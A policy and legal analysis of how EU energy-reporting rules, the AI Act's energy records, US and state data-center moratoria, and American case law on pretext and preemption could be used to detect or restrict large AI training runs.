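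Training is also easier to interrupt than a service with customers waiting. In 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when the grid was under strain. A regulator could lawfully encourage more such agreements, which would lead companies to pause training before other work. But the agreements would also make training sites more attractive to utilities, which might connect them sooner. A limit on swings in a site's power demand would not stop training for long either, because a company could smooth the demand by using batteries or by running useless calculations on the chips during pauses in training.

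## What do EU reporting duties reveal about training?

EU law makes data centers report their energy and water use every year. The reports might help a regulator notice a training run, but they can't stop one. A separate EU law, the AI Act, makes developers record how much energy a model used. The energy reports cover each site but don't name the models trained there, and the AI Act's records may not include where a model was trained.

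### What operators report

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023, requires member states to make data center owners and operators publish information about their sites. Sites with less than 500 kW of computing equipment are exempt, as are those that serve only defense or civil protection. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a more detailed rule under the directive, sets out what operators must send to a European database and how they must measure it.

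Operators report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year. They file a separate report for each data center, even when several share a campus. In a colocation data center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator reports for the whole building and may collect its customers' figures anonymously. The report may therefore not show that an AI developer uses the site, and the operator may not know what the developer's servers are doing.

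| Indicator | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment |
| Total energy | Everything the site consumed in the year, including cooling, with backup generation also measured separately |
| IT energy | The part that reached the computing equipment |
| Water | Total water input, and how much of it was drinking water |
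| Waste heat | Heat that someone outside the site reused, and the temperature of the site's waste heat |
| Renewable energy | Amounts from certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation |

The database uses these figures to calculate several ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy

A site that consumes 97 GWh, of which 81 GWh reaches the computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. The ideal is 1.0, with no energy spent on cooling or lost in power conversion. PUE doesn't measure how much computation the chips do with their energy. If a company switched to chips that needed half the energy for the same work, its PUE might get worse, because some of the building's other consumption would stay the same. A 4 MW site and a 400 MW site can also have the same PUE, so the ratio doesn't help find large training runs.

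Operators also report two less prominent indicators, computing capacity and data traffic, but neither reliably identifies training. The method for calculating server capacity relies on ratings designed for ordinary processors, so it is a poor measure of AI chips. Traffic is measured in and out of the building. A training run moves enormous amounts of data between chips but fairly little to the outside world, so a site with high energy use and low traffic would be a good candidate for AI work. But a chatbot's written answers also take up little bandwidth, so traffic is better at separating AI from video streaming than training from inference. In March 2026, the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) proposed dropping the traffic indicators because parts of the industry had trouble reporting them.

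### A 100-day run in an annual report

The base-case training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 97 GWh, or about 40 MW for 100 days. An annual report gives only the year's total energy use. Spread over a year, 97 GWh equals a constant load of 11 MW, which a web-hosting company could easily draw. If half the run fell on each side of New Year, each year's report would show the equivalent of 5.5 MW. A run of 10^25 FLOP would look like a constant load of 1.1 MW.

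Installed power also lets an official estimate how heavily the equipment was used. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would need about 34 MW of computing equipment, which would consume nearly 300 GWh in a year at full power. If the operator reported only 81 GWh of IT energy, the equipment would have run at 27% of its capacity on average. This fits a 100-day run followed by 265 idle days, but it also fits a half-used site that hosts banking software all year.

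In practice, a company probably wouldn't leave 29,000 AI chips idle for 265 days. It would use them for experiments or serving customers, which would raise the site's total consumption to about 350 GWh. The report would then show a site that was busy all year, but not whether a training run took place or when it began and ended.

The figures are better for ruling out large training runs. At the base-case efficiency, 350 GWh is enough for at most 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site can't have done a larger run that year. A site that used 2 GWh almost certainly didn't reach 10^25 FLOP on its own, although it could have contributed to a run divided among several sites.

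The reports also arrive late. If a run started on January 1, 2026 and ended on April 10, its energy use wouldn't have to appear in the database until May 15, 2027. By then the company could have released the model and replaced it with another. Many operators don't report at all. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) puts the number of data centers that must report at about 770, and cites an unnamed Commission official who said only half had reported this year. A site's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't exist or is too small to matter.

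### Who can see the figures

Under Article 5 of the 2024 regulation, each member state can see the reports from its own territory and the Commission can see all of them. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The regulation classes these figures as commercially sensitive to protect them from requests under EU rules on public access to documents and environmental information.

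The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. A 97 GWh training run would be about 0.14% of the 68 TWh that EU data centers consumed in 2024. The published size categories don't reveal much either, since the largest covers everything above 10 MW, from a 12 MW hosting center to a 1,000 MW AI campus.

A very large site might still show up in a small country's figures. The regulation withholds a country's average for a size category if the category contains fewer than three data centers, but it sets no such minimum for the country's total data-center energy use. A 100 MW site running at full power adds 876 GWh a year. If a country had only a few small data centers, anyone who compared the totals from before and after such a site opened would notice the increase, though they would have to guess what the site was doing.

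The EU may not be able to keep all of this secret. The directive requires operators to publish their information except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality, while the delegated regulation treats every site's report as confidential. EUDCA, the European data-center industry association, calls the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and says member states will have to choose between them. A journalist or a neighbour could also request the information under the EU's directive on environmental information, which requires authorities to weigh the public interest in each case and forbids them from using commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions. Data on fuel burned in a site's own generators might count as information on emissions, but data on electricity bought from the grid probably wouldn't.

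### The 2026 labels and the plan for minimum standards

Some information about individual sites should become public by mid-August 2027, when the first EU data-center labels are due. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), adopted on September 21, creates the labels. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, each label will show a site's grades for energy and water, from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or lower earns an A, and a PUE above 1.9 earns a G. The corresponding limits for water are 0.1 and 1.0 liters per kilowatt-hour. The label will also give the site's location and size category, and indicate whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat.

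The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), part of the March draft, contain a longer list of what a label should show, including the names of the site and its operator, the date it opened, and the share of its energy from each kind of renewable source. The list omits energy consumption and installed power, and it uses the same size categories as the database, so the largest sites would again be listed only as "above 10 MW". The draft also made the location less exact, replacing the municipality with a statistical region of typically 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants.

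The names on the labels would be the most useful part for someone looking for training sites. If operators comply, the labels will form a public list of nearly every sizeable data center in the EU, which researchers could compare with satellite images, planning records and company announcements. However, a colocation site's label would name the landlord, not the AI company renting the space.

The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) explains that the regulation had to pass a two-month scrutiny period in the European Parliament and the Council before it could take effect. If the Commission notified both institutions on the day of adoption, the period ended around November 21. Either institution could extend it by two months, so in early December it was still uncertain whether the labels would go ahead as planned.

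Minimum performance standards would require data centers to save energy, which the labels do not. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) lists a public consultation open until December 14, 2026, followed by a legislative proposal in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to the proposal, so Mereu's expectation that the standards will become binding in that same quarter is too early. The thresholds under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites by 2030 and below 1.3 for the design of new ones. Sites would also have to run entirely on renewable energy, although they might be able to meet this requirement by buying certificates.

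A PUE limit would probably increase the amount of training a site can do. If a site can draw at most 100 MW from the grid, about 67 MW reaches the computing equipment at a PUE of 1.5. At 1.3, about 77 MW does, enough for 15% more computation. This serves energy policy, because the same electricity does more work, but it undermines any hope of using the standards to restrain AI.

Future versions of the scheme could reveal more. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that the Commission must review the rules by the end of 2028, and may then consider partial auditing of the reports and indicators of how well the computing equipment performs. An indicator designed for AI chips would let officials estimate a site's computing capacity much more accurately than they can from its power, but it wouldn't show how the site divided that capacity among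 jobs.

### The energy record for each model

The AI Act's energy duty applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. At the base-case efficiency, 10^23 FLOP of training would use about 97 MWh, a thousandth of the energy in the 10^26 FLOP example.

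The company that puts such a model on the EU market (the "provider") must keep technical documentation about it. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, including the computation used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Providers using the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice report training energy in megawatt-hours, but may omit the figure if a cloud or hardware supplier hasn't given them essential information.

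Providers don't routinely file this documentation, but they must hand it over if asked by a national authority or by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. Neither the public nor companies that build products on the model have a right to see the energy figure. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

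The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, although the provider can try to rebut this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Energy use does not trigger the presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, and Annex XIII lets it gauge training computation from the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training. EU law therefore already accepts energy use as rough evidence of computation.

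A provider's energy figure is weak evidence of how much computation it used if the provider calculated the energy from the computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP but records 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If it calculates the energy from that false number, it gets about 9 GWh, and the two figures in its file agree. A meter at the data center would have measured 97 GWh, which would have contradicted the false figure. The Act does not require a meter reading or an independent check of one.

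### May the AI Office look in the energy database?

A company can train a large model in Europe without telling the AI Office and still comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties fall on providers, and a company that uses a model purely for internal research may never become one. But a company that intends to sell the model in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training ends, since it will usually know in advance how much computation the training will take. The AI Office therefore has a legitimate reason to look for large runs that a future provider should have declared.

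The AI Office is probably allowed to use the energy database, at least as a source of leads. The 2024 regulation gives access to "the Commission", and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so passing a site's report from the energy department to the AI Office doesn't make the report public. The regulation's preamble says the data should support planning and decision-making by the Commission and member states, and help them assess how sustainable data centers are. The preamble doesn't mention AI enforcement, but the regulation doesn't expressly restrict the data to energy policy either.

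The closest precedents come from competition law. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use information from one investigation for a different purpose, but could open a new investigation to check what it had happened to learn. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the court barred national authorities from using information they had received from the Commission as evidence under other laws. They did not have to ignore it, however, and could treat it as a reason to open their own proceedings. In both cases, competition law expressly limited how the information could be used. The energy regulation has no equivalent limit, so the AI Office's position looks at least as strong as that of the authorities in those cases.

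If the AI Office notices something odd in the energy data, its safest course would be to request the company's documentation under the AI Act. Fining the company on the basis of the energy data alone would be much riskier. The Commission would also invite a claim of misuse of powers if it demanded extra figures under energy law only to search for AI models.

The AI Office might have trouble knowing whom to ask. Its power to demand information covers the provider of the model concerned, but doesn't clearly extend to a colocation company, which only rents out data-center space. If such a company owns the suspicious site, the AI Office might have to rely on it to volunteer its tenants' names.

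### Would matching the two records work?

Suppose the AI Office obtains a developer's documentation, which lists one training run of 97 GWh. Reported energy use at the developer's only EU site was 354 GWh for the same year. The difference of 257 GWh is enough for 26 undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP. But an honest company would show the same difference if it spent the rest of the year running experiments and serving customers, so a large unexplained remainder is normal.

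Matching a developer's documentation to a site's energy report would sometimes catch a false statement. If a developer said it had trained the model entirely at a site that used 50 GWh that year, but reported more than 50 GWh for the training, the AI Office would know that either the location or the energy figure was wrong. But a company that wanted to hide a run would leave it out of its documentation, and the site's energy use not attributed to documented training would be somewhat larger.

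Most leading models would have no matching site in the energy database, because it covers only data centers in the EU. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the company trained them. The three largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's ranking, for example, are all in the United States. The AI Office can ask for the energy records of models trained there, but it has no European site report to compare them with.

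Readings over shorter periods would be much more useful than annual totals. A chart of a site's power use every 15 minutes would show a 40 MW load starting, continuing for 100 days and stopping, unless other work masked the changes. The March draft would have made many operators keep roughly this kind of record, by requiring renewable certificates to match a site's consumption in 15-minute periods where such certificates were available. According to Linklaters, the July revision dropped this requirement from the basic indicator and kept it only for a separate indicator about new renewable capacity. Operators who want credit under this stricter indicator will still need detailed consumption data, but they will send the database only an annual figure. With the detailed readings and the tenant's name, the AI Office could ask a company to explain a particular 100-day load, but EU energy law doesn't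 require operators to report either.

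## Have legislatures tied data-center construction to AI safety openly?

The environmental and energy laws described so far have other purposes, so anyone who uses them against dangerous AI has to rely on some other harm. A legislature can avoid this problem by naming the danger in a new law. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, takes this approach and would ban the construction of large AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. Many states and towns have adopted moratoria of their own, but their official reasons are electricity, water, noise and land.

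### What the federal bill would do

The U.S. Senate bill, which would pause data-center construction, begins with sixteen findings. Only one is about a data center's footprint, that of a Meta site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The others quote or describe the views of prominent people in technology and business on subjects such as mass unemployment, surveillance and human extinction. They include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They also cite a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

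The ban covers any site used for AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also covers any site larger than 20 MW that has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack.

The bill would ban starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading" of such a site. Work on half-built campuses would stop, but existing sites could keep training. If used only for training, Amazon's New Carlisle campus could do roughly 110 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year at the base-case efficiency. The bill would bar the company from finishing its 100 MW site, but if the site were already complete, the company could train any model there.

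The bill also doesn't define "upgrading", so it is unclear how tightly it would limit existing sites. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with better ones, each site's computing power would stay roughly where it was. If it doesn't, a site could keep adding computing power without drawing more electricity, as chips become more efficient. The stricter reading is plausible because the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks. But the definition also includes all other equipment on the site, with no exception for environmental improvements, so a court could conclude that replacing dirty turbines with cleaner ones was illegal too.

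The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

1. the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to check that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
2. workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent it from displacing jobs;
3. new data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of affected communities.

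One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Federal approval is the condition closest to the safety goal, but it applies when a company releases a product. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval, and thieves could steal it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. These conditions are better understood as the sponsors' opening position in a negotiation, much as Jacobin proposed.

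The bill would require the Department of Energy to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing. For someone looking for training runs, this would be clearly better than the EU's confidential annual reports. A 40 MW run that began on January 1 and lasted 100 days would add 40 MW to the site's average for the first quarter, but only 11 MW to its average for the year. The reports wouldn't have to cover models, chips or computation, which is strange for a bill mostly about the dangers of AI. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building illegally.

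The export limits are meant to keep developers from simply building abroad. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use in any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands. The United States has no such laws, and few if any other countries do, so Britain and Germany could lose access to American AI hardware. Chips already abroad could keep running, and foreign chip makers would have a strong reason to expand.

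### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with the same provisions and nine cosponsors on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House bill went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce committee. On November 17, several current and incoming House Democrats held a press conference at the Capitol, with supporters still calling for a vote, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

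Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which somewhat improves the bill's chances. But the bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, would probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The sponsors say plainly that they want to slow AI down. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up" with AI. Ocasio-Cortez mentions surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, as well as "existential harm". Other supporters care more about the effects of the data centers themselves. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about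 energy prices, the grid, and air and water pollution. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute argues for a federal ban because developers respond to local opposition by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker protections.

Some Republicans also support moratoria. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for one in November, after his party's losses, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley has investigated OpenAI over an incident involving its AI agents, but the data-center bill he cosponsored in February is about protecting households from higher electricity costs. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that the cost problem is real but a national moratorium is a "blunt and economically costly response". He added that a coalition that wants accountability may not be willing to stop construction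 nationally. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the moratorium bill, because a senator whose main concern is electricity costs can instead support a law that makes data centers pay for their own power, which would do nothing about AI safety.

### Maine and New York

Legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists proposals with size thresholds from 1 MW in Virginia to 50 MW in South Dakota, and one in Wisconsin that would prohibit existing data centers from operating. Unlike a ban on construction, such a ban could stop a training run in progress.

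Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, while a council studied their effects on electricity customers, the grid, the environment and the economy. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. In a message from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in Jay. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto. The dispute was about jobs in Jay, and the safety of AI models played no part in the governor's explanation.

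New York then became the first state with a moratorium in force. On June 4 the legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The moratorium that took effect, however, came from a separate executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

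Hochul's order is narrower than the legislature's bill. It pauses discretionary state environmental permits, but not local permits, for new or expanded data centers that can use at least 50 MW, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing are exempt, as are projects whose state applications were already complete. The bill, with its 20 MW threshold, would cover a 40 MW site dedicated to a 10^26 FLOP training run, but the order would not. It isn't clear when the pause ends, because the governor's press release gave a limit of one year but the order set no deadline for the study that must be finished first (Phillips Lytle, 2026).

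The stated concerns of New York's order are electricity demand, water, grid reliability and costs, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. These resemble the concerns in Maine's bill.

### Local moratoria

Local moratoria are far more common. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, counted 222 moratoria, some only proposed, on energy and computing projects across 30 states by April 2026. About 207 of them covered data centers. Most are recent, with 59 from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. McGuireWoods gives a more cautious figure of over 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in August.

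A local moratorium usually takes one of two legal forms. A town can adopt an interim zoning ordinance, which temporarily removes data centers from the list of permitted land uses. Or it can ban their construction under its police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Many states require a formal ordinance, while Georgia lets local governments use a simpler resolution. The median length in Bommarito's sample was 365 days, though extensions are common.

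The official reasons vary from place to place:

- **DeKalb County, Georgia** was worried about pollution and nuisance. In July 2025 it adopted a 100-day moratorium in response to a campus planned on about 95 acres. Its resolution cited diesel emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and electricity rates. The county has extended the moratorium several times.
- **Dane County, Wisconsin** put more weight on land. The resolution before its board cited farmland, property values and public services, and found that data centers were inconsistent with the county's development plan, according to Dane County. The board approved an 18-month pause on permits for the largest sites and sent it to the county executive, IB Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium* reported.
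- **Seattle** acted mainly to protect its electricity system and customers. Four companies had asked the city's utility about five data centers with a combined demand of 369 MW. In June 2026 the council passed an emergency ordinance against new sites above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW), according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026).

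Seattle's moratorium is also the strongest candidate for one aimed at AI itself. Before the vote, members of the public raised AI-driven job losses and government surveillance as well as water and climate, Common Dreams reported. But the council told city departments to study the grid, water, utility rates, land use, local jobs and public health. Debora Juarez, the councilmember who sponsored that instruction, said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers."

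Other local governments seem to follow the same pattern. Bommarito found that the concerns recorded in moratoria closely match those residents usually raise, such as water, electricity rates, noise and property values. Few local governments, if any, have officially stopped construction because a trained model might be dangerous.

### Why Congress can say what a town can't

Sanders can cite the risk of extinction openly because Congress has the power to act on it. Congress has no general police power, so it would probably rely on its power over interstate commerce. Building a data center that sells computing to customers across the country is clearly commercial. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), which upheld a ban on shipping goods made by workers paid below the minimum wage, the Supreme Court held that Congress decides the purpose of such a regulation. Congress could therefore restrict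 construction because it fears AI, even if data centers did no environmental harm.

State legislatures have police power, so they can legislate directly about public safety. New York's legislature could have named AI misuse as a reason for its moratorium, although federal law might override a state's attempt to regulate AI. The governor had less freedom because her order works through environmental permits, which agencies can generally refuse only for reasons their statutes allow. If she had cited human extinction, a developer could have argued that those statutes don't cover it.

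A town has only the powers its state gives it, and states differ widely. About 31 apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government can do only what state law expressly or implicitly authorises. "Home rule" states give at least some local governments broad authority unless state law forbids something. In *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975), Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a county's emergency moratorium because the zoning statutes gave it no power to adopt one. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, later decided that it couldn't lawfully impose a blanket moratorium either, and began requiring special approval for each data center instead. States can also override home rule, as West Virginia did in 2025 when it passed a law forbidding local moratoria on data centers.

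Geography also limits local power. The chair of Dane County's board noted that the county's moratorium could legally apply only in towns, WisPolitics reported, so a developer could look for a site in a city or village.

The AI Now Institute argues in *Protect Constituents from AI Harms* that local governments have the power to protect residents from the harms of AI. This is true of some harms; a city can usually decide, for example, whether its own police use facial recognition. The argument is much less convincing as a basis for using zoning law to stop a training run whose worst effects might occur on another continent.

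A moratorium is temporary, which makes this harder. Courts expect a local government to use the pause to study the problem and then write permanent rules. Suppose the county where the company wants to build its 100 MW site adopts a one-year moratorium because of noise. It can hire an acoustic engineer and set a decibel limit. If it adopts the moratorium because an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, it has no obvious study to commission, and it almost certainly can't license AI models afterwards. Congress can license them, so a moratorium that ends with a federal approval system makes legal sense.

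County officials who fear AI therefore have a strong incentive to write only about noise. The company may then sue and argue that noise was never the real reason.

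## How do American courts treat a regulation with a hidden purpose?

Courts' treatment of a regulation with a hidden purpose depends mostly on whether an agency or a legislature made it. An agency has to give reasons, so a court can compare them with the evidence. A legislature usually doesn't have to, and judges are reluctant to ask what its members really wanted. The main exception is a state law close to a subject that Congress has reserved for federal regulators. In those cases, the state's purpose can determine whether courts uphold the law.

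### The citizenship question

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that this reason was contrived.

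The evidence was unusually good. Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentioned voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale." He first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff then helped write the request. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

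The Court objected that the only reason Ross gave did not explain his decision. It didn't find any single step improper, and it accepted that a new official may arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it.

Challengers rarely get as much evidence as they did in the census case. A judge normally looks only at the agency's file and the explanation it gave at the time, because questioning officials about their motives intrudes on another branch of government. To get evidence from outside the file, a challenger needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior." In the census case, the government did not dispute that its file was incomplete, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Even so, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered evidence from outside the file too early.

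The Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons just because it might also have had unstated ones, and that politics, foreign relations and national security routinely influence policy. The air agency director's order to turn off the company's turbines is therefore fairly safe in court if the permits are missing and the fumes are real, even if the director also fears the model. The director who cited "air quality" over a missing signature, while letting hospitals fix the same defect by post, is in much the same position as Ross. State law, rather than the federal statute in the census case, would govern a county agency, but state courts generally review an agency's reasons in a similar way.

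A regulator who openly states the real purpose of an order may still lose in court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. An air regulator would probably lose on that ground if he justified an order about a data center's turbines by writing that the AI model being trained there might help someone make a biological weapon.

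The pretext ruling may also be fragile. Chief Justice Roberts wrote it, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The more conservative Justice Barrett has since replaced Ginsburg. Justice Thomas objected in his dissent that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He predicted that opponents of every controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand internal documents.

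The Court sent the decision back to Ross without holding that the question itself was unlawful, so he could have tried again with a better explanation. But the government had to print the census forms, and it gave up two weeks after the ruling. Timing would matter just as much to a company halfway through a 100-day training run. If a court set aside the shutdown order and the turbines came back on, the company might finish the run before the agency could write a new order.

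### Stretching an old statute

An agency can be sincere about a regulation's purpose and still lose in court because its statute doesn't authorize the regulation. During the Covid pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who couldn't pay their rent. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures to prevent disease from spreading between states and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with other people, sometimes in another state, and infect them.

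In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions by six votes to three. The majority thought evictions affected infection much less directly than fumigation did. It also expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political importance. The majority said the CDC's reading of the law would have let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

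The Court applied similar reasoning to air pollution in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets EPA base its limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." EPA had traditionally based these limits on ways an individual plant could run more cleanly. Its 2015 Clean Power Plan based them partly on moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held, again by six to three, that Congress had not clearly authorised EPA to decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. Lawyers call this requirement of clear authorisation the major questions doctrine.

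If EPA limited AI training nationally because the power plants that supply it pollute the air, the rule would have the same weakness as the Clean Power Plan. EPA would be deciding how much an industry should do rather than how cleanly a plant should run. The rule would probably have a worse weakness too, because EPA knows less about AI training than about power plants. The Court found no dishonesty in either case, so a sincere concern about pollution would not save the rule.

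The doctrine is much less of a threat to a single permit decision. Turning off one company's turbines because it has no permit is an ordinary use of the Clean Air Act, even if the turbines power an important model. The doctrine also concerns federal agencies and statutes. State courts decide for themselves how far a state's water or zoning law extends.

### Nuclear power and the states' reasons

Under the Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts also infer preemption where a company can't obey both laws, where a state law obstructs a federal aim, or where federal regulation of a field is so comprehensive that it leaves no room for state law.

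The Atomic Energy Act leaves radiation safety to federal regulators, while the states keep their authority over electricity prices, land use and the need for new power plants. The Act preserves a state's power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards." A state's purpose therefore matters far more in nuclear cases than it usually does, which makes those cases the best guide to how judges might treat a state data-center law if Congress ever reserved AI safety for federal regulators in the same way.

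California had banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that there was a workable way to dispose of used fuel. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). According to a later ruling published by FindLaw, the Court relied on a report by a legislative committee, which had reasoned that without a disposal method, storage would fill up and reactors might have to close, leaving customers with unpredictable costs. The ban depended on whether a disposal method existed, not on whether it was safe enough. The Court warned that California could not have adopted the same ban for safety reasons.

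Many Californians must have supported the ban because they feared nuclear waste. The Court didn't investigate whether they had, since the economic reason was plausible and the state had put it in writing.

Vermont's legislators tried to follow California's example and did it badly. Under two state laws, the Vermont Yankee reactor could not operate after March 21, 2012 without the legislature's approval, so legislators could close it by doing nothing and never give a reason. The owner, Entergy, sued. The trial judge found references to radiation safety in the legislative record "almost too numerous to count," according to The Commons' *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee*. When a witness reminded one committee that the state could not regulate safety, its chair, Senator Ann Cummings, replied, "OK, let's find another word for safety."

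In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's ruling that federal law preempted both laws, though Entergy closed the reactor in 2014 anyway because it was losing money. Vermont's economic reason for the laws was also harder to believe than California's had been. When California acted, a local utility usually generated its own power and passed its costs on to its customers. Vermont Yankee sold power into a competitive wholesale market, so local customers no longer automatically paid for its waste. A state that blocked a data center to protect electricity customers would have a similar problem if the site generated all its own power.

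In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company with a deposit at Coles Hill argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste. Federal law covers those later stages but not mining on private land. Six justices upheld the ban but did not agree on why, and the Court was divided over how far to look into the state's motives.

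Justice Gorsuch, with Thomas and Kavanaugh, wrote that preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why it did it. He warned against "misadventures into hidden state legislative intentions." Justice Ginsburg, with Sotomayor and Kagan, thought this went too far. She accepted that a court may examine a state's reasons when the state regulates something federal law closely controls, such as building a reactor. But according to SCOTUSblog, she thought a state may restrict an earlier activity within its own authority even if a later one is under federal authority. Chief Justice Roberts, with Breyer and Alito, dissented. According to The Regulatory Review, he argued that Virginia could not regulate mining with the purpose and effect of indirectly regulating the later stages.

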